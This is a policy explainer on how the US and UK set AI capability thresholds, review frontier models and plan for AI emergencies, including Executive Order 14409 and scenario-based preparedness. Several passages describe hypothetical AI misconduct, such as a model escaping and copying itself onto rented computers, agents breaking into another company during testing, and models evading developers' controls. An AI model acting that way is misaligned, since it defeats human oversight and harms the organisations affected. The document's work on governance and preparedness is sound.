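The easiest quantity to measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

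As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but a tenth below the former American one.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) explains that regulators like compute because a developer knows the figure before training starts and the work needs expensive hardware. But she calls compute a screen rather than a definition of risk, because training methods improve and developers can add abilities cheaply after the main training run. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every eight months (an invented figure), an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about 27 months. The American threshold would then cover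 the first dangerous model but miss later ones that used less compute. A compute threshold can also trigger a review too early, when a developer uses a lot of compute on a model that turns out to be poor at hacking.

A test score measures ability more directly, but it depends on luck and on how the test is set up. Suppose the threshold is at least five successes in ten attempts at a cyber range. A model with a true success rate of 40% would cross it by luck about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time. The review will come too late if testers give the model weak tools, and it may come too early if they leave defenders out of the cyber range.

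Demonstrated uplift is closer to what a government wants to know, but the evidence is slow to gather. A threshold that required a statistically significant result could miss a real effect, as may have happened in the Boston laboratory trial. A trial can also trigger review too early if it gives participants a well-stocked laboratory that real attackers would lack.

Real incidents are the most convincing trigger for a government review, but they usually come later than other triggers, since the first serious incident may be the disaster that review is meant to prevent. Counting near misses as well lets a review start earlier, but a badly designed test could then trigger a review of a model no more dangerous than its rivals.

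A government could combine these, using compute to decide which models to test, test scores to decide which models need a closer look, and incidents to decide when to reopen a decision.

### If-then commitments

Developers have their own thresholds, usually set out as *if-then commitments*. A company promises that if a model gains a certain ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying the model further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include capability thresholds, protection for model weights and limits on deployment.

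None of the twelve is Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) likewise lists frameworks for five Western developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A government that relied on developers' commitments would therefore get no trigger for review from some of the companies that release the strongest open-weight models.

The companies that have thresholds set them for different risks. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that can do AI research, but for cyber attacks the company committed only to keep investigating. OpenAI's April 2025 policy had a cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy also covered harmful manipulation. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. The same model could therefore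 trigger new safeguards at one company and none at another. A company can also reword its own threshold, as Anthropic did for biology in 2026.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, adds lower "pre-hazard" thresholds, which a company can check with inexpensive preliminary tests before its models become dangerous. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a threshold at half the dangerous length gives 4.7 months' notice. One at a quarter gives a little over nine months, about the time the government in the earlier example needed to replace its equipment. However, a sudden jump in ability could carry a model past both the pre-hazard threshold and the dangerous level at once, with no notice.

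### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Section 3, which contains the main provisions on thresholds, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary review system.

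The benchmark measures what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a certain level becomes a *covered frontier model*. The text in the Federal Register assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon representatives. The phrase could cover only where to set the threshold, or also whether a particular model has passed it.

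The benchmark does not cover biology, so a model that could help a team develop a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. For biological threats, the government still depends on CAISI's testing agreements and on the thresholds that developers set for themselves.

Under the voluntary system, a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the *trusted partners* that will get the model early to strengthen their defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

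In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release "to other trusted partners", which may be much earlier than public release. Much of the press has misreported this. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

Suppose a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government could have the model from 1 April on the press's reading, but from 30 January under the order, three months before the public release. The two readings would give the same date if the company released the model to everyone at once. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government one day of access and still be taking part.

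By its own terms, Section 3 also does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But officials keep their powers under other laws. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, and developers will consider that when deciding whether to volunteer.

The Congressional Research Service says the system could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give hostile actors a new target. The order provides no funding beyond what Congress has already appropriated.

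### The framework that only some companies have seen

The administration finished the framework by 3 August 2026. The next day, officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The officials also said they would hold a public event to promote it. People in the industry worried that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

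*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that those companies included most open-source developers. A large developer that knows what reviewers look for can prepare months ahead, while a small one has to guess. Groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September, and no report of its publication had appeared by 4 December.

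Outsiders therefore know little about how the system works. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's result, or even disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. Politico has reported that the reviews would cover only the most advanced models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, they would not have covered Kimi K3, and the government would have had to test it separately, as CAISI did.

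Observers still disagree about how voluntary the system is. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favours federal AI rules, complained in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement "de facto licensing". The two would disagree about how strict the rules should be, but both objected that the rules were not public.

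### Secrecy and the export-control precedent

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some of this secret. Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do. That could help it attack and defend computer networks, and it would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. A published benchmark would also show hostile states which attacks American officials think models can carry out. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark, which is why Scale AI keeps its chemistry questions private.

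De Mooy accepts that the government should classify some technical detail, but argues that it can still publish the threshold. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The rules specify a key length in bits for encryption and a level of performance for computer hardware, so a company can work out whether it needs a licence, while the government keeps its methods of assessment secret.

The comparison is good but imperfect, because a company chooses the length of an encryption key and knows it exactly, but discovers a model's hacking skills only by testing, and the results change with the tools used. Publishing one number for AI would therefore give less certainty than publishing a key length. De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on compute or on broad categories of capability, followed by classified tests. A developer would know before training finished that a review was likely,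 but would not see the test questions.

She also wants the government to publish how long reviews take and how they end, and to let a developer release its model if the review runs past its deadline. To restrict the model after that, officials would have to name the law that allows it and give their reasons in writing, and the developer could appeal. The two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during the summer shows why this matters, because nobody outside could tell when the review period had started or what would have justified extending it.

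Secrecy also limits early warning. When the NSA decides that a model has passed the threshold, its decision is in effect a warning, but a hospital that never learns of it cannot act on it. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, under criteria the government had not published, and most hospitals and water companies were presumably not among them. The government could announce that a model had passed the threshold without revealing how it attacked anything. The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is convincing, but the case for concealing that a review took place, or what it concluded, is much weaker.

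Other governments publish more. The EU's compute threshold is in its legislation, and the AI Office's code lists the risks that developers must assess. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards body National Technical Committee 260, has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks. These principles are vaguer than a threshold, but developers can at least learn from them what the authorities care about.

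### Who judges

The ambiguity in the order matters because the same official may both write and apply the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order that way, and argues that nobody outside the NSA with the right expertise could catch its mistakes. The NSA may be the government agency best able to judge a model's hacking skills. But it also carries out its own cyber operations, so it has an interest in how widely a powerful model spreads.

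The Federation proposes adding federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

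This would be an improvement, but it would protect the reviews from developers' pressure better than from the government's. The centres rely on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, for much of their work, so an assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold was wrong. Publishing the number of disagreements between assessors and the NSA would help outsiders judge whether the check was working.

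Qualified assessors may also be scarce. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that certified assessors and agreed methods for severe-risk tests do not yet exist, and expects both to take several years to develop.

Anthropic has suggested that a court make the final decision on whether to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, its draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could ask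 a federal judge to suspend the model. No other agency could order a suspension.

A judge would give developers the hearing that De Mooy wants. But "imminent" is a high standard for an early warning system. Evaluators might find that a model could greatly help a bioweapons team without knowing of any team that planned to use it, and a judge might refuse to act until one did. Developers could also pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

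### CAISSI's shrinking public role

The civilian testing centre, CAISSI, would be an obvious counterweight to the NSA, but it has weakened since the spring. Its director lasted less than a week in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* (NDTV). Arvind Raman, the official who oversees its parent institute, has been running the centre temporarily. The White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating reports of software flaws.

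In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the new order. The Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a dispute within the administration. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role. White House advisers such as David Sacks worried more that excessive testing would slow companies down, whoever did it.

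The centre was still publishing some findings in July, when it and UK AISI released the assessment of Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and the public heard much less about American ones.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports the administration's reason for bringing three of the centre's senior officials under the White House: poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders should be closer to White House decision-making on AI. The move could get the centre's warnings to decision-makers sooner, but also make it somewhat less independent.

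UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, compared with the centre's $10 million, and the difference affects what the public learns. The British institute published the results of its Zero Energy test along with the mistake in its set-up, so outsiders could give the results less weight, which they can't do when an American review is secret.

But money has not given UK AISI legal power. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop dangerous ones. The institute tests what companies agree to show it. Both governments depend on companies' cooperation, but Britain's tester is better funded and the public can usually read its findings.

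### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to handle contacts with groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Despite its name, it deals with AI in general.

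The White House has released few details of the Super Intelligence Force's powers. Most of what the public knows comes from a charter that The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. The force will look at AI risks to finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, as well as biological threats and dangers to the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its scope is much wider than that of the NSA's benchmark. It has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects that include standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. The report is due in February or March 2027, depending on when the 120 days began.

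Under the charter, the force will also study whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* adds that the force may consider automated alerts. Such a requirement would fill much of the gap left by the state laws, which mostly apply only after someone has been hurt.

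Nothing published gives the force power to set the cyber threshold, block a model or enforce the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed in September. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* makes this point about the accord. The force has nevertheless begun to supervise the accord in practice. On 3 December its members met the signatories, who agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that missed those dates would face embarrassment, but the government has announced no legal penalty.

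### Does a security framing concentrate power?

Clayton now leads both the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and the force that advises the president on AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that such appointments make decisions about model safety look like matters for executive discretion and secrecy. Dangers to consumers, privacy and civil rights then get less attention. For instance, a secret cyber benchmark would not detect a model that treated loan applicants unfairly.

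In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht takes the security risks more seriously but shares some of the worry. He expects officials to keep asking developers questions that have no fully reassuring answer, such as whether someone might steal a model or get around its filters. A developer can usually offer only odds, which an intelligence official may not accept. Each emergency then leaves the government with a little more control, even when nobody intends it and officials later reverse some of their actions.

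He also thinks this control could last. Governments failed to suppress strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software, but frontier AI depends on scarce chips and large data centres, which a state can watch. A government could use its own AI to monitor everyone else's. This part of the argument fits closed models much better than open-weight ones, which anyone can copy once a developer has released them.

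Leicht proposes that civilian agencies share the power with the intelligence services, Congress with the president, and outside organisations with the government. That seems better than denying the dangers, since models have already broken into real companies' systems and someone with access to secret intelligence has to judge what hostile states might do with them. These are reasons for the NSA to test models, but they don't justify letting it set the threshold alone or leaving Congress to learn the results from newspapers.

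If a few officials run the review system in secret, they are likely to hear much more about false alarms than about missed threats. Companies have access to the White House and will complain if the threshold is too low, while the hospitals, utilities and customers put at risk by a high threshold won't know until an attack.

### A public hazard scale or gradual buffers

Two 2026 proposals would replace the single classified threshold with a broader standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which the Washington Sun posted in November, calls for a public scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write the scale within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, so a model with dangerous biological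 skills would count as hazardous even if it couldn't hack.

This scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Each biosafety level specifies the equipment and precautions a pathogen requires, with stricter requirements for more dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as federal examiners do at large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

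Mehta's two-layer warning system, published in July, combines a clearinghouse for reports with safety requirements that rise gradually. It applies to models that companies use internally. Mehta borrows the second layer from banking rules, under which a bank with riskier loans must hold more capital. The main measure is "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R its reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed models. A model with a C of 2 × 10²⁶, an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.1 has a score of 10²⁵. If the company connects it to many more systems and R rises to 0.6, the score rises sixfold, although the model hasn't changed. The company would have to add safeguards such as isolating the model from networks, limiting its tools or deploying it more slowly.

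Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers with better access. Under the paper's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary access through the developer's interface. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves under pressure. Little testing or erratic behaviour also leads to tighter controls.

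| Design | What triggers action | Who decides | Would the public know the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a cyber benchmark | NSA director | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Yes |
| Public hazard scale | Hazard level for weapons, cyber attack or loss of control | Several agencies, with independent examiners | Yes |
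| Mehta's buffers | Gradual scores, plus dangerous-capability tests | A government coordinator | Partly |

Under gradual requirements, unlike a single threshold, a developer gains little by keeping its model just below the next step. The requirements also adapt when a company changes how it uses a model. But Mehta's main score is a poor measure of some threats. It contains no term for biological knowledge, so a model with little autonomy could score low and still be very useful to a weapons team. The score also depends on how a model compares with the rest of the industry, so when a rival releases a more autonomous model, the older model's score falls even though the model is just as useful to an attacker as before. Mehta does allow the result of a dangerous-capability test to tighten the controls immediately, which would catch some of these cases.

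The public scale is easier to use for early warning. If a new model were rated at the second-highest cyber level, a hospital could look up what that meant, as a laboratory does with a biosafety level. The levels would be harder to write than biosafety levels, because a virus's properties change slowly, while a model can become more dangerous in an afternoon if someone gives it better tools. Each level would therefore have to specify the tools and budget as well as the score. Six months is also short if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that some tests will take years to develop. The agencies could start with cyber attack, for which test ranges and several months of results already exist, and add biology and loss of control as the tests improve.

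## Choosing preparations that hold up in many scenarios

A government that has ranked its threats can prepare for the ones at the top, as Britain did with influenza before Covid-19. Or it can describe many possible emergencies, work out what it would need to do in each, and build the abilities needed in the most emergencies. The second approach is called *capability-based planning*. Here a capability means something a government can do, such as shutting down rented computers, rather than something an AI model can do.

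Similar methods shape American defence planning and Dutch flood protection, but Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody had seriously applied them to AI. Britain comes closest with its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities but had no set of AI scenarios to test them against.

### From scenarios to ratings

Mengesha and colleagues use a different set of three yes-or-no features for each of their four classes of threat.

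| Threat class | The three features |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Does anyone intend the harm? Do only a few people have the AI capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological misuse | Does anyone intend the harm? Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? Do only a few people have the capability? |
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
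| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |

For example, if a criminal gang let an open-weight model attack hospitals on its own, that would be an intended attack using a widely available capability without human approval. If a developer's agents broke into another company during a test, that would be an unintended attack using a capability that few people have. When several scenarios fit the same combination, the team picks the most severe. Eight scenarios in each of four classes would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so the set is not quite complete.

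The team then lists capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each capability in each scenario, raters answer yes or no to whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

They also give two scores from 1 to 3. *Effectiveness* runs from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. *Externalities*, or side effects, run from financial and operational costs alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people the threat barely endangered. The scale is deliberately coarse because a few raters can agree more reliably on a rough order than on fine distinctions.

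### How the decision rules can disagree

Once a government has the ratings, it needs a rule for choosing what to build, and Mengesha and colleagues offer five. Suppose it is considering three capabilities: a lead agency named in advance, the power to cut off access to rented computers, and teams that repair damaged computer systems. The ratings below are invented. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects. "Essential" means the response would fail without the capability.

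| Invented scenario | Severity | Lead agency | Computer cut-off | Repair teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware spreads through hospitals | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 1, essential |
| Criminals run a stolen model on rented computers | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2, essential | 1, 1 |
| A group releases an engineered virus | 2 | 2, 1 | no need | no need |
| A model escapes and copies itself onto rented computers | 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 3, essential | 2, 1 |

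Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | Conditions | Lead agency | Computer cut-off | Repair teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Effectiveness 2 or more, side effects 2 or less | **4** | 1 | 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, side effects 2 or less | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness 2 or more, side effects 1 | **4** | 0 | 2 |
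| Load-bearing | Essential, effectiveness 2 or more | 0 | **2** | 1 |
| Worst-case | As load-bearing, but only at severity 3 | 0 | **1** | 0 |

The no-regret rule favors naming a lead agency, which helps a little in every scenario. The worst-case rule favors the cut-off, which ranks last under the no-regret rule because it could also affect hospitals and banks that rent computers. The worst-case rule doesn't include side effects, so a government that adopted it could end up with a drastic power and no limits on its use. In this example, the government could afford to follow both rules because naming a lead agency costs almost nothing.

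### What the pilot found

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the researchers did the rating themselves. They treat the rankings as tentative. The results are better evidence that the method is workable than that any particular capability should come first.

Two kinds of coordination, getting institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start on coordination before agreeing how much risk to accept. But these labels are broad enough to fit nearly any emergency, which may partly explain why they ranked so high. Coordination also seems to help in many scenarios but rarely to decide the outcome. Under the decisive-only rule, getting institutions to act counted in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use counted in 32%.

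The team measured readiness by the gap between needing a capability and being able to improvise it. It put the gap at 36% for cyber attack, 38% for biological misuse, 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. Biological scenarios had few such requirements. The team had not scored the severity of its cyber scenarios, so officials can learn little about cyber attack from the worst-case results.

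The pilot's practical advice takes few resources to follow. Governments could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and check whether officials already know the people they would need at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and Covid-19, governments built these contacts only after the trouble had started.

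### Plans, drills and outside experts

Other proposals cover fewer scenarios in more depth. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined three: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the US government would detect the threat, how it would respond and what it lacked.

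In the first scenario, some of the developer's employees see the danger coming but don't know whom in government to tell. A grid of ratings would probably not show that gap. Two of the ten recommendations address it directly: regular government interviews with developers' staff, and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency. The others include inspectors based inside AI companies, written plans with triggers, and regular drills.

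CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) organises its advice around three abilities: noticing new risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. It recommends reviewing each incident afterwards and holding exercises that include companies and non-profits.

Neither proposal would help much if the government couldn't find enough people who understand the technology. LawAI, a legal think tank, addresses this problem in *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Even the faster routes for hiring outside experts usually take three to six months, and a top-level security clearance can take over a year. Experts' stock options also create conflicts of interest.

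LawAI therefore proposes a reserve corps of experts whom the government vets, clears and trains in advance, then calls up for short periods. This would be cheaper than employing hundreds of specialists permanently, and the experts' knowledge would stay current because they would keep their ordinary jobs. The corps would also be useful in emergencies that nobody had anticipated. But an AI company may be least willing to lend its experts during a crisis, when it needs them itself.

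By early December 2026 the US government had carried out some of this advice, mostly in part.

| Recommendation | Proposed by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve of outside experts | LawAI | Ordered in June, at least as a first step |
| Group coordinating AI security across agencies | CNAS | A version exists, under the intelligence director |
| Stronger federal testing centre | CNAS | Events have gone the other way |
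| Regular drills | Wasil and colleagues, CNAS | Exercise scheduled for early November |
| Better protection of model weights | Wasil and colleagues | Voluntary partnerships ordered in June |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Wasil and colleagues | No federal requirement |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the government's personnel office to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve within 120 days, by early October. Officials could meet that deadline without recruiting anyone.

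The US Tech Force is further along, with about 500 engineers (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). But they serve in agencies for two years, so they are extra staff rather than a reserve. In March, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposed adding a Tech Force Reserve.

CNAS wanted the White House science office and the National Security Council to lead the coordinating group. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that President Trump instead put the intelligence director in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. CISA has no visible role in it, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. That omission is odd because CISA would help hospitals and utilities during an attack.

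The November exercise was to rehearse AI-enabled cyber attacks with agencies' security chiefs and monitoring-centre heads, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026). The announced participants did not include the companies that CNAS wanted to involve.

### Preparations for cyber attack and biological misuse

A preparation needs someone responsible for it and enough time to finish. The table combines current cyber measures with older biological ones because the clearest published deadlines for biology come from a memorandum President Biden issued in October 2024.

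| Preparation | Who must act | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the most dangerous flaws in federal systems | Federal agencies | 3 days per flaw |
| Strengthen ordinary organisations' defences | Every organisation that uses business software | A few months |
| Rebuild CISA's workforce | CISA and the Department of Homeland Security | About a year |
| Move to encryption that quantum computers can't break | Agencies, infrastructure operators and software companies | Several years |
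| Plan secret tests of models' help with biological and chemical weapons | Energy and Homeland Security departments, federal testing centre | 7 months (2024 deadline) |
| Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | White House science and pandemic offices | 18 months (2024 deadline) |

The three-day rule covers only federal agencies. Executive Order 14409 also tells CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, but private hospitals don't have to follow them. CSIS wants Congress to pay for repairs at small businesses, local utilities and open-source software projects, which may know what to fix but lack the money to do it.

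Gold Eagle, the White House's clearinghouse for software flaws, can't order companies to fix them. When it launched in July, the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

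Governments can be slow to rebuild capacity they have cut. CISA lost about a third of its workforce after Trump returned to office. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said the agency probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. It has since added more than 200, but in September about 250 recruits were still waiting for clearance, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. If open-weight models can match a new cyber capability within four months, hiring that takes a year has to begin before the warning arrives.

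One useful cyber measure requires only that Congress renew an existing law. The law, passed in 2015, protects companies that share information about digital threats and is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

Biological preparations have a less certain future. The two deadlines are from the Biden memorandum, as described in RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024). Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's public text sets no biological tasks, but it provides for a classified annex.

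Some biological defences don't depend on AI policy and would help whether or not an attacker had used an AI model. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying, and health services can stockpile protective equipment. The stockpile has to exist before an outbreak, because vaccines come too late for the first wave. Britain approved the first Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

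### Low-regret measures and costly restrictions

Calling a measure "low-regret" is easy, so it helps to have a test. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, set five conditions:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
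- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risk proves unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

These conditions were written for AI systems that automate AI research, but most of them also apply to cyber attack and biology. Faster software updates easily meet them, since they restrict nobody's research and also stop ordinary criminals. Checking DNA orders easily meets them too. New encryption costs more, but organisations will need it anyway if quantum computers improve. The US government urged organisations to adopt it in December while saying that AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber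 systems* (2026) reports.

A ban on open-weight models does much worse. It could meet the first condition if it covered only the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall published weights. But it would slow the spread of AI, have downsides even if no attack came, and put a country that acted alone at a disadvantage. A government might still need such a ban one day, but the ban would not be a low-regret measure.

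The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 costs little, but its secret rules favour the companies that have seen them. Even if the government published the rules, a developer that volunteered might have to wait while a less cautious rival released its model.

Some drastic powers are easy to prepare but very disruptive to use. For example, a government could decide in advance who may order rented computers to be cut off, what a judge must approve and how to restore service, then rehearse the procedure without disconnecting anyone. Fist and colleagues reason similarly about slowing AI research. They aren't sure the benefits would outweigh the harm, but they want the government to be able to do it if necessary.

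People will still disagree about what counts as low-regret. For example, Fist and colleagues recommend measures to extend the American lead over China, to allow more time for managing risks. Someone who thinks competition with China is itself a main source of danger could regret those measures a great deal.

### Biased lists and thin budgets

Critics can still object that a list of scenarios reflects the people who wrote it, because fixing the features in advance exposes their bias but doesn't remove it. Mengesha and colleagues' preference for severe scenarios adds another bias, and giving every scenario equal weight makes the result depend on how many of each kind are on the list. In the invented example, adding three more hospital attacks would raise the repair teams' decisive-only score from one scenario in four to four in seven, even though the danger hadn't changed.

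A government could have several teams draw up lists of scenarios independently and trust only the capabilities that do well on every list. It also needs to revise the lists. American planners kept using scenarios from the mid-2000s long after the threats had changed.

The other objection is that preparing for everything spreads money thin. This matters little for coordination, because choosing a lead agency costs little. In cyber defence, officials can set priorities within a broad programme. ExecutiveGov reports that Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, tells agencies to concentrate on flaws that attackers already use or that threaten essential services.

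The objection applies more strongly to the rating method, which largely leaves out financial cost. A capability whose only drawback is its price gets the best possible score for side effects, whether it costs £5 million or £5 billion. Officials would have to compare costs separately before buying anything.

Spreading money too thinly would do the most harm in preparing for loss of control of AI. If a response really needs 12 capabilities at once, a government that pays for only six may get little protection from them. It could fund the full set for one scenario, or start with the capabilities that are also useful in other emergencies and admit that it isn't yet ready for loss of control.

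## A worked case: the US and UK response to Claude Mythos in 2026

The American and British governments went through most of these decisions in about four months because of Anthropic's Mythos models. Three models were involved, and commentators often confuse them. Anthropic announced *Claude Mythos Preview* on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June it gave an upgrade, *Claude Mythos 5*, to a small number of trusted partners. The same day it publicly released *Claude Fable 5*, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. Hersman, for instance, mistakenly refers to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in the spring, as Mythos 5.

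| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 15 April | British ministers write to business leaders |
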